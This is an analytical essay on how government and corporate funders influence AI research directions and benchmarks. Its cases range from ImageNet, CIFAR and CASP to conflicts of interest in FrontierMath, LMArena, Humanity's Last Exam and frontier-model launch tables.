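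Garcia and Katirai point out that AnyVision's main clients included Israeli authorities, who used its systems in the occupied Palestinian territories. Face recognition tends to be less accurate for people who are not white, so a fairer system could make it easier to monitor Palestinians, but it could also misidentify fewer people. A better score on the metric could lead to either result, and entrants who cared only about fairness still worked on a problem that suited the sponsor. They might have done similar work anyway, since many researchers were already studying bias in face recognition.

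### Did benchmarks and corporate money create a single-method field?

Koch and Peterson make the broadest claim about funders' influence. They argue that benchmarks and corporate investment together turned AI into a "monoculture" devoted to ever-larger deep learning models.

They don't blame benchmarks alone. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers already competed on accuracy but used many methods, including decision trees, probabilistic networks and support vector machines, which separate examples into categories by drawing boundaries between them. Computers and datasets were still small enough for all of these methods to be competitive. Reviewers and theorists also valued qualities other than accuracy, such as simplicity.

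In their account, this changed after a neural network easily won a major image recognition contest in 2012. Neural networks kept improving as they got bigger, and large technology companies could afford to build bigger ones. Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences, published between 1993 and 2018, for terms associated with five approaches to AI. The number of deep learning papers rose very rapidly from 2013, while work on the other approaches stayed roughly level.

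Researchers might also find it hard to leave the leading method if conferences expect a record score, because the safest plan is then to make a small improvement to the current best system. Suppose the best system scores 92%. A small change that raises it to 92.3% is publishable, while a new method that scores 88% may not be, even if five more years of work could take it to 97%. Researchers can therefore abandon the new method without any funder forbidding it.

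This is a plausible account of how a field can get stuck, but deep learning also worked much better on many tasks, which gave researchers a good reason to switch. "Deep learning" also covers many designs and training methods, so a count of five broad approaches can't show how much variety there was within the largest one. Researchers kept using the other methods, whose share of the field shrank because the rest of it grew.

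The timing also makes it less likely that corporate grants started the shift to deep learning. Deep learning took off in 2013, but companies still funded under 2% of papers at leading conferences in 2015. Most of their funding arrived after researchers had begun to change direction. Companies could still have influenced the shift through their employees, who were already writing many papers. Their later spending probably helped keep the field on the same course.

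Comparing subfields also gives little support to the theory that company money makes researchers concentrate on the same few benchmarks. Language processing had the highest share of company-funded papers, at 11%, so if the theory were right, concentration should have risen fastest there. Koch and colleagues found that it rose less there than in the field as a whole. However, the funding differences between subfields were small, and a subfield can use many datasets while relying on one method.

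The field became much more concentrated on deep learning, and benchmarks probably made it harder for researchers to move to other approaches. The evidence that company money caused this is weaker, especially for the years when the concentration began.

### What does it cost to change a scientist's topic?

Myers estimated that a US biomedical scientist would have to expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%. AnyVision got 151 people to work on its contest, at least briefly, even though a £17,500 sponsorship or a €1,000 first prize looks far too small by that measure to redirect anyone.

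Entering a contest is much easier for researchers than changing topic, since they can reuse most of their code and return to their old work the next month. There is no comparable estimate of how much it would take to bring about a lasting change of topic in AI.

A field can also change direction without any researcher changing topic. If half of a field's 1,000 researchers work on neural networks, and another 1,000 join who all choose neural networks, the share working on other methods falls from 50% to 25%. Koch and Peterson's publication counts fit this pattern, since papers on other methods held steady while deep learning papers rose sharply, but the counts can't show whether individual researchers switched topics.

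If newcomers are responsible for most of the change, a funder could spend much less than Myers's $4 million by offering scholarships to students who have not chosen a topic yet. It might not have to pay them at all. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into industry, so students have a reason to learn what companies are hiring for. That influence would not appear in any paper's acknowledgements. It would also not show up in a comparison of grant winners with losers, because both groups would have started out with the same employers in mind.

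### An experiment that could settle the question

A funder with more good applicants than money could choose among them by lottery. Canada's computing service already cannot meet most of the demand for its graphics chips, so not all researchers would get what they requested even without a lottery.

Every applicant would submit a research plan, and reviewers would remove the weak ones. The lottery would then give some of the remaining applicants computing time for a topic the sponsor had chosen, and give others nothing. A third group could receive the same amount of computing time for any topic, to show whether the sponsor's conditions had an effect beyond that of the extra resources. Five years later, people who did not know who had won would classify everyone's papers by topic. The effect Myers found in biomedicine faded after four to five years, so a shorter study could mistake a temporary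 change for a lasting one.

Suppose the share of papers on the sponsor's topic came out like this:

| | Before the lottery | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who did not apply | 10% | 15% |
| Applicants who lost | 40% | 45% |
| Applicants who won sponsored computing time | 40% | 55% |

The sponsor caused only part of the final gap of 40 percentage points between winners and non-applicants. Selection accounts for 30 of those points, which were there before the lottery because the programme attracted people who already liked the topic. The steering effect is the other 10 points, the final gap between winners and losers. The topic also became 5 points more popular among people who won nothing, which might have happened without the sponsor.

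If researchers' shares had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the experiment would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. A funder unwilling to hold a lottery could compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, but would need more applicants.

A lottery among individuals would still miss much of a benchmark's influence, since the losers can download the same dataset as the winners. If the losers also moved to the sponsor's topic, the measured effect would shrink even as the sponsor's real influence grew. To measure this influence, a funder could pair similar tasks, such as translating two languages with comparable amounts of text, and randomly choose one task from each pair to get a public dataset and an annual contest, while the other waits several years. Researchers could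 then count the papers on each task by groups the sponsor had never funded. Any extra papers on the sponsored tasks would measure how much a funder can influence people it does not pay.

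## Which major advances came from outside the main funders' priorities?

Neural networks, the ImageNet photographs and the protein program AlphaFold all changed AI, but none began as something a defence agency or an advertiser needed. Some of their funding came from a Canadian research institute and a US health agency, whose aims differed from those of DARPA or Google's advertising business.

### ImageNet

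Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher, arrived at Princeton in January 2007 and got an office next to the linguist Christiane Fellbaum, as Schwarz (2025) recounts in *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*. Fellbaum worked on WordNet, a database that sorts about 150,000 English words into 117,000 groups of synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. A German shepherd, for example, is a kind of dog, which is a kind of mammal. Li decided to illustrate each entry with thousands of photographs.

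Most of her colleagues were trying to improve their models. Li thought that the shortage of examples was the bigger problem, partly because children see so many things while they are learning to recognise objects. Li and Deng, in *Where have we been?*, a history of the project, describe their first plan, which was to have undergraduates check candidate photographs from the internet. They allowed for 40,000 categories, 10,000 photographs in each and three people checking every photograph, at two photographs a second:

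40,000 × 10,000 × 3 / 2 = 600 million seconds, or about 19 years

That is 19 years of work for one person labelling around the clock. At $10 an hour, it would have cost about $1.7 million. Li and Deng also considered having software do part of the labelling, but a dataset made that way could only be as good as the software of the time. They then found Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Between 2007 and 2010, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries labelled the photographs. ImageNet grew to 15 million images, while PASCAL VOC, the European contest that inspired Li and Deng's own, had about 30,000.

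Li has said that she applied for federal grants for the project and won none. In their history, Li and Deng thank the Mechanical Turk workers but don't name a funder. The refusals show that a benchmark can take over a field without first winning a government agency's support. They don't prove that the agencies disliked the idea, since reviewers turn down many good proposals, and the 19-year estimate suggests that they had reason to doubt this one.

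Researchers adopted ImageNet because it was free and far larger than its rivals, and because it had an annual contest from 2010. The contest used 1,000 of ImageNet's categories. According to *Datasets*, 118 of them were breeds of dog and only three were kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. A police force or an advertiser would have chosen very different categories. The dog breeds suited researchers, who wanted to know whether a program could tell very similar things apart.

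A program could make five guesses about each photograph, and the scorers counted an error only if all five were wrong. A program shown a Pembroke Welsh corgi could therefore also guess "Cardigan Welsh corgi" without penalty. From 2010 to 2016, the number of entries rose from 35 to 172, and the best error rate fell from 28% to 3%. A person who tried the task got 5.1% wrong.

The most important result came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Li and Deng had expected their dataset to bring breakthroughs in recognising objects, but they list the revival of neural networks among its unexpected outcomes. Although they had built the benchmark, they had no more control over its use than a sponsor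 would have had. They were also surprised that few researchers used the WordNet hierarchy and that most trained on about one million of the 15 million images.

### CIFAR and neural networks

Hinton had been working on neural networks for decades, and for most of that time they were unfashionable. In 1987, soon after moving from the United States to Toronto, he became a fellow of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). Sandusky (2024) writes in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* that CIFAR and Canada's national science and engineering council both supported his research despite widespread scepticism. Federal and provincial governments and private donors fund CIFAR, according to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*.

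In 2004 about 15 researchers, including computer scientists and biologists, met at a Vancouver hotel to ask CIFAR for a programme of their own. Mel Silverman, a physician who advised CIFAR on which programmes to back, did not share the usual view among computer scientists that the idea was crazy. He noticed that the others went quiet whenever Hinton spoke. On his advice, CIFAR gave the group about $10 million over ten years.

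Hinton led the programme for those ten years. Its early members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with him. They had promised both to study how the brain learns and to build machines that learn, so the programme was not aimed at any product. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* lists four renewals, the latest in 2025.

The sum was small. Split equally among 15 people, it would have been about $67,000 each a year, and the ten-year total was less than ARPA's 1963 grant to MIT would be worth today. CIFAR chose people who already believed in neural networks, so it did not have to persuade anyone to change topic. The programme may have mattered mostly for the next generation. In 2005 it started a week-long summer school with 28 students, and the school now has more than 2,700 alumni.

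It's harder to say how much credit CIFAR deserves. Sandusky was writing for the institute, which has an interest in telling this story. Unpopular ideas that came to nothing after ten years of funding get little attention, so one success can't show that backing outsiders usually works. Hinton also had a university post and other grants, and would probably have continued without the programme, but it's less clear that the group would have stayed together.

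### Handwriting from the Census Bureau

Neural networks had other supporters in the 1990s, including the Bell Labs researchers who made MNIST from NIST's handwritten digits. NIST had released its collection to help computers read forms. *Datasets* explains that about 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote the collection's training examples and 500 high school students wrote its test examples.

MNIST combined the two groups before dividing the digits into new training and test sets. It also centred each digit and scaled it to the same size. These changes made learning methods easier to compare, because the training and test digits came from the same source. They also removed some of the difficulty of reading real forms, where the writers may differ from those in the training data and the digits are rarely centred.

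The makers introduced MNIST in a 1998 paper that showed what neural networks could do, and LeCun kept a list of the best results on his website. By February 1999 it included these:

| Method | Digits misread |
|---|---|
| Simple linear classifier | 12.0% |
| Comparison with the most similar training digits | 5.0% |
| Best support vector machine | 0.8% |
| Best neural network | 0.7% |

The gap between the last two is ten digits in 10,000, which could be luck. In the early 2000s, support vector machines and related methods took the lead for a time. A benchmark that LeCun and his colleagues had designed to show off neural networks thus helped promote the main rival to neural networks.

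Researchers have cited the MNIST paper more than 30,000 times. NIST had focused on the practical problem of reading forms, but most people who used its digits wanted a small, clean test for new methods.

### A protein contest with a health agency's money

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take years. The US National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), wanted computers to predict it from the amino acid sequence. NIGMS's *More Than 25 Years of Competition and Collaboration Advance the Prediction* (2021) gives medical reasons for this goal, such as finding drugs and understanding the effects of mutations.

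John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) in 1994. Every two years, the organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures the laboratories are about to publish. Teams receive only the sequences and predict the structures, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results. CASP works much like DARPA's speech contests, except that the winner doesn't get a grant or a prize.

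The main score, the Global Distance Test, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and measure how far each amino acid is from its proper place. The usual version is:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right position, and P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within two, four and eight. If 40% are within one ångström, 60% within two, 80% within four and all of them within eight, the score is 70. A prediction can therefore earn credit for getting the overall shape roughly right, so teams had a score to improve even when nobody could get the details right.

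Moult, quoted in Chen's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, thinks the contest saved researchers from spending years on methods that turned out to be "duds". For years, typical scores ranged from the 30s to the 50s. In 2020 AlphaFold, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, scored in the 90s. Its neural networks had learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that now holds more than 200,000 structures from laboratory experiments. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

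NIH funded the test, while the winning entry was paid for by DeepMind's parent company, which earned most of its money from advertising. Moult believes DeepMind chose the problem because it could show "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* (2026) quotes him and also reports that AlphaFold brought Google prestige but little direct revenue. If Moult is right, the test helped attract a very expensive research team that NIH didn't have to pay. One NIH grant for CASP was worth $638,990 in 2024, according to NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*.

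But DeepMind had other reasons to be interested. NIGMS says that AlphaFold's developers were partly inspired by watching people play Foldit, a protein-folding computer game. *AI for scientific discovery is a social problem* (2026) goes further than Moult and argues that DeepMind succeeded precisely because of the groundwork CASP had laid. That seems too strong, because AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank and DeepMind could have tested it privately on structures it had held back. Without CASP, though, biologists would have had much less reason to believe the results.

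### After the grant

NIH had supported CASP since 1994, but its grant period ended on 31 May 2025. The contest still held its 17th round in 2026, with more than 100 research centres taking part, and the organisers presented the results in Rome at the end of November. CASP's website still names NIGMS as its sponsor, though that may be left over from the old grant. The grant never covered much of what the contest needs, because laboratories supply the unpublished structures and teams pay for their own research.

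The organisers also changed the tasks. Progress had levelled off in 2024, and CASP (2026) set out to encourage breakthroughs where deep learning "has yet to deliver". One new category was immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target, which matter for designing medicines. Deep learning was also weak on RNA and DNA. In recent tests, it usually predicted their structures no better than older methods did, and both failed badly without a similar known structure to work from.

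A Chinese team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories of an international protein structure prediction contest, including immune complexes. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes how the team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the most promising structure. The report's information came from the supercomputer center and concerns rankings, so it doesn't show how close the winning predictions were to the real structures.

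By August 2026, DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team, though some of the researchers had left for other projects more than a year earlier. Other groups were already extending the work, and Moult did not expect the decision to slow them down. A company can reasonably stop once it has solved the problem it chose. The health agency's problem was larger, because many proteins change shape as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes or how drugs will bind to them.

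Other organisations have tried to repeat CASP's success. In June 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation, launched a contest to predict how a human cell responds when scientists silence one of its genes. The organisers hope it will advance the simulation of cells as CASP advanced the prediction of protein structures. The institute released measurements for 150 genes as training data, used another 50 for a public leaderboard and held back 100 for the final ranking.

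The Lacuna Fund paid for datasets on African languages and farming, subjects that large companies had neglected. These datasets may go unused, and they are unlikely to attract as many users as MNIST, which suits almost any learning method. Citations would be a poor measure of their success, because a set of crop photographs that helps one farming service in one country may be worth the cost even if no paper at a leading conference mentions it.

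### Was it the chips, or did neural networks simply work?

Two good explanations for the rise of neural networks have little to do with funders' priorities. The first is that neural networks suited the available chips. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. Graphics chips, which Nvidia and others developed for video games, can do thousands of such calculations at once. A decision tree is harder to speed up this way because each question depends on the answer to the one before.

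In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use its graphics chips for work other than graphics. Many people doubted that it was worth doing. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* argues that AlexNet would have been impossible without CUDA and would not have succeeded without ImageNet. Nvidia paid for CUDA, but it intended the platform for many kinds of calculation and had not set out to revive neural networks.

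The second explanation is that researchers switched to neural networks because they got better results. ImageNet supports this, since fashion is unlikely to explain a lead of 11 percentage points. CASP is even better evidence, because neural networks also won there, with a different funder, a different metric and judges who compared each prediction with a laboratory result. They did not win on RNA, so the contest was not simply rewarding whatever method was popular.

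These explanations overlap. On MNIST in 1999, neural networks and support vector machines performed almost equally well. On ImageNet in 2012, with much more data and much faster chips, a neural network was far ahead. How well a method works depends partly on how much data and computing power it has. Koch and Peterson similarly attribute deep learning's success to these two factors. But the money for them came from many sources. Gamers bought the chips, members of the public put their photographs online, and laboratories around the world spent decades working out protein structures.

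The largest funders therefore did not decide which advances AI would make. They did not ask for ImageNet, and most of them had given up on neural networks when CIFAR supported the research. Most company money arrived later, once neural networks had begun to outperform other methods.

These cases fit a weaker claim much better, which is that funders influence which problems have enough data and a trusted test, but have much less control over which method succeeds. Funders can also keep a small group working on an unpopular idea long enough to find out whether it works. Protein structure prediction had a trusted contest for 26 years before AlphaFold, along with a growing public archive of structures to train on. RNA now has the contest but far fewer known structures, so a funder who wants a similar breakthrough there might do better to pay for laboratory work than for another model.

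## Who pays for the tests that rank frontier models, and does it bias them?

NIH, which had no stake in DeepMind, funded the contest that established AlphaFold's reputation. The tests that rank frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, often have closer ties to the companies whose models they rank. OpenAI paid for a well-known mathematics test and could see most of the answers. Other tests come from companies that build products on the models. Medical researchers have measured how often sponsored studies favour the sponsor, but no one has yet done the same for AI research.

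### What is in a launch table?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two models are the same underneath, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. The product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists scores on 14 tests but not who made or paid for the tests. It refers readers to the system card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model before release.

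In the table below, a dash means that neither Anthropic's page nor Google's equivalent answers the question.

| Test | Work it measures | Maker | Known ties and access to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | Cognition | Cognition uses OpenAI's models in its coding agent |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Coding | – | – |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | Zapier | Zapier sells workflow automation |
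| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research | – | An outside company, Artificial Analysis, also runs it |
| CyScenarioBench | Cybersecurity | – | Each developer's models get different tasks |
| CVE Rediscovery | Cybersecurity | – | – |
| De novo binder design | Protein design | – | – |
| WANDR | Searching for information | – | – |
| OSWorld 2.1 | Using a computer | University of Hong Kong researchers and others | The makers run some models themselves |
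| RoboDojo Sim | Robotics | – | Anthropic ran it internally |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Office work | Artificial Analysis | – |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Most projects are private |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Most questions are public |
| Chartography | Reading charts | – | – |

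Companies made or helped to make five of the six tests whose makers are listed in the table. Zapier and Cognition sell products that do the kind of work their tests measure. They have good reason to want an accurate test, since they need to know which model to use, but they also have good reason to define good work as whatever their customers pay for. Of the 14 tests, six cover coding, office work or using a computer, and none is specifically about teaching, translation or giving medical advice.

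Google DeepMind lists 17 tests for Gemini 4 Carbon, its latest model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, has 40 rows of scores. OpenAI has since released an update, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes mainly for professional work. Counting different versions of a test as the same, only three of Anthropic's 14 tests (AutomationBench, Terminal-Bench-Science and OSWorld) also appear in both other companies' tables, and seven appear in neither.

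A developer can choose tests that suit its model. Anthropic includes a rival's score for 11 of the tests it reports, and an Anthropic model leads on ten. A Google model leads on 15 of Google's 17. The newest model often leads on merit, so these results don't prove that either company picked its tests unfairly. Both companies also published results in which their models lost.

OpenAI identifies at least 12 of its 40 rows as its own tests. Eight of those 12 have no score for another company's model, compared with five of the other 28. Without a rival's score, a reader can't tell from the row how hard the test is or how well a rival would have done.

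Test makers are often also customers or partners of the labs whose models they test. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra quotes praise from staff at Cognition, Epoch AI and the ARC Prize Foundation, all of which made tests in the post's table. Cognition also built the newer version of FrontierCode, which OpenAI used to promote GPT-6.2 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The praise may be sincere, but a test maker with these ties might find it awkward to say publicly that its partner's new model is disappointing.

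### One test, several scores

The three tables also disagree about the same models on the same tests.

| Model | Test | Anthropic's table | OpenAI's table | Google's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 68.1% | 64.6% | 63.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 52.6% | 52.6% | 43.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.1 | 79.5% | – | 80.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | OSWorld 2.1 | 83.5% | – | 76.8% |
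| Claude Opus 5.5 | OSWorld 2.1 | 87.2% | – | 87.2% |

Google attributes its science scores to Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.1 scored nine points lower in those results than in Anthropic's table. Differences in settings, such as how long a model may work on a task or whether its safeguards are on, are a more likely explanation than favouritism, since Anthropic also gave OpenAI's model a higher score than OpenAI did. These differences matter a great deal because Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by only 6.5 points on this test in Anthropic's table.

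OpenAI discloses some of its testing choices in footnotes. It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles, after changing two settings in the software that runs the model. For FrontierCode, it added instructions to avoid unnecessary complexity and follow the existing code's conventions. OpenAI says it did not design the settings for ARC-AGI-3 or optimise the instructions for FrontierCode. A developer can make many such reasonable choices, and if it tends to keep the ones that help, its scores will rise without the model improving.

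### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI approached several possible funders before making a deal with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It can see all the problems, and the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50.

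Epoch published the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced a model called o3, with a record FrontierMath score of about 25%. *bruce's shortform* points out that on the same day, Epoch released a new version of its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Many people learned of the deal only in January 2025, from an online post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

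Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement either. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most believed only Epoch would use their work. Epoch's contract limited what it could tell them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that it should have pushed harder for permission to be open, particularly with the contributors.

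Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train on the problems. One commenter told Epoch to get the agreement in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. It then emerged that Epoch had not finished the holdout set. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called for a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen, and objected that OpenAI would own the holdout problems too.

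The deal gave OpenAI an opportunity to cheat, but there is no evidence that it did, so *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) goes too far in arguing that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". An OpenAI employee said that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development, and there was little time to do so. The public version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This lower score doesn't show that OpenAI's original score was false, because the public version used less computing power than the one OpenAI had announced and Epoch used a different selection of problems.

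Epoch could look for an unfair advantage by comparing OpenAI's model with a rival's on both sets of problems:

advantage = (OpenAI's score on visible problems − its score on hidden ones) − (rival's score on visible problems − its score on hidden ones)

Suppose OpenAI's model gets 70% of the visible problems and 55% of the hidden ones, while the rival gets 62% and 57%. The visible problems seem to be five points easier for the rival, so OpenAI's unexplained advantage is ten points. But 50 hidden problems are too few to be sure this advantage is real. If a model's true success rate is 60% on both sets, luck alone can easily produce a gap of up to 15 points between 250 visible problems and 50 hidden ones. The hidden problems could reveal blatant memorisation but would probably not be enough to detect a modest advantage.

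The benchmark also had errors, a problem unrelated to who could see it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. The corrected collection has 338 problems, including 43 in Tier 4, the hardest level. Epoch AI now states on the page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, according to OpenAI, and Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 87.8%. These percentages correspond to 40 and 36 correct answers on the tier's 41 private problems. Anthropic's model had no special access, yet it beat an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 83%. So special access isn't necessary for a high score, though these results can't rule out that it helps a little.

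### LMArena

LMArena ranks models by popularity. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, so that the chance of model A beating model B depends on the difference between their ratings, R:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

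A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests. Nobody can memorise the answers, because visitors keep asking new questions and the questions have no official answers.

LMArena became a company and raised $100 million in May 2025, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office. It raised another $150 million in January 2026. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, whose models appear on the leaderboard. LMArena sells evaluation services to some of the companies it ranks.

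The main criticism of LMArena comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), in which Singh, Nan and colleagues found that a few developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The practice began before those investments.

Choosing the highest-rated of 27 versions raises the score even if all the versions are equally good. If random error typically moves each rating by ten points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. That is enough to change a model's place in a close ranking, although a 20-point advantage predicts winning only 53% of contests against an equally good model.

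Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had received a combined 29.7%. To see whether the data helped, they trained a model on varying amounts of it. Its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. That test used an AI judge and questions taken from the site, so it doesn't show that the model would have gained as much with human voters. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard.

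LMArena replied that the study contained errors and that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked. It had published its policy on private testing in 2024, and saw no sense in publishing scores for models that the public couldn't use. It has a good point about luck, because new votes after a model's release should gradually correct an inflated rating, but they won't remove an advantage that comes from learning what the site's visitors like. A company that tries 27 versions may find one that voters really prefer, perhaps because it is more cheerful, but that is no more useful for other work.

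An experimental version of Llama 4 that Meta had adapted for conversation came second on the leaderboard, but the version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the company's "results were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, published Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote its 2,500 questions on subjects from ancient languages to chemistry, competing for $500,000 in prizes. The two organisations also kept some questions private to check for models that had memorised the public ones.

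Scale AI's customers include companies whose models are tested on the exam, and Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025. There is no sign that the purchase helped Meta's scores, and the top models on Anthropic's list come from companies other than Meta. But a data company may benefit from publishing a hard test if developers then buy data to do better on it.

The way the makers chose questions influenced the scores more. They accepted a question only if the leading models of the time got it wrong. This kept the exam difficult, but it also favoured questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers those correctly is marked wrong.

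Suppose experts submit 10,000 questions, 5% of which have a wrong official answer, and the exam drops any question where a model's answer matches the official one. If models can solve 90% of the 9,500 sound questions, only 950 of those remain. Nearly all of the 500 faulty ones remain too, so about a third of the final exam is faulty. The real proportions are uncertain, but FutureHouse, a research non-profit, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted the official answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions.

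The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on HLE-Diamond and GPT-6.2 Astra second. The best score on the original exam has risen from 8% in early 2025 to 74.2%, which Fable 5.2 achieved using tools such as web search. The exam was valuable to developers partly because scores started so low, which left a lot of room for impressive gains.

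### Famous problems as company benchmarks

Open problems in mathematics can also serve as a benchmark, and nobody has to write them for that purpose. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major open problems, but said that companies were harming mathematics by racing to solve them as a benchmark. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, and a solution is only a proxy for that understanding. A company gets publicity for a solution even if nobody learns much from the proof.

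Ten days later, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that it was consulting mathematicians about how to review and publicise its results. By then, one internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems.

Open problems have an important advantage for testers, because no solution exists for a funder to see or a model to memorise. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a set of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, and a computer checks the proof. The benchmark avoids most of the old arguments about access to FrontierMath, but it rewards what the medallists criticised.

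First Proof (2026) comes closer to what the medallists want. In October, 30 expert reviewers graded five AI systems on ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. The reviewers didn't know which system had written which solution. They judged the explanations and references as well as the mathematics, and a wrong answer scored worse than none. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but only four of its solutions had adequate references. Another system, built on Astra, solved nine, but a third of its solutions got negative average scores for their explanations. A test that counted only correct proofs would not have shown these weaknesses.

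### How large is the sponsor effect in medicine?

A sponsor effect is a tendency for results to favour whoever paid for the study. The best measurements come from medicine. In a 2017 Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh and colleagues combined many comparisons of drug and device studies and found that company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the independent studies reported favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

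The usual checks for poor methods did not explain the difference. Even when trials are well run, sponsors can get better results by comparing their drug with a weak alternative, choosing a measure that favors it, or leaving disappointing trials unpublished. Companies may also fund trials mainly when a drug already looks promising, which would produce a difference without any bias.

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) cites a more dramatic result from nutrition, where studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely to be favourable as independent ones. The original study compared odds, which makes the gap sound larger than it is. If half of the independent studies were favourable (odds of one to one), odds seven times as high would mean that 87.5% of the sponsored studies were favourable, less than twice the independent share.

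### What has anyone measured in AI?

Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers on language processing and found that 27.65% had at least one author from industry. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, then reached 36% in 2022. It was 35% at EMNLP, a leading conference, and 18% at workshops. Only 2.68% of all papers came entirely from companies, so most papers with an industry author were collaborations with academics.

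They count every paper with an industry author as having a conflict of interest. This definition is reasonable, but it can't show whether the conflict changed anything. They suggest comparing what researchers published before and after joining a company. That would help, although people who join a company may already be changing their interests.

The evidence about benchmarks is more indirect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* measured unequal access to data and showed how it could raise scores, but it did not compare tests by who paid for them. Fable 5.1's different scores show how much a test's settings can matter. To measure a sponsor effect, researchers would need many benchmarks with known funders and scores for the same models on all of them. They could then check whether each company's models score higher on the tests it paid for than their results on other tests would predict.

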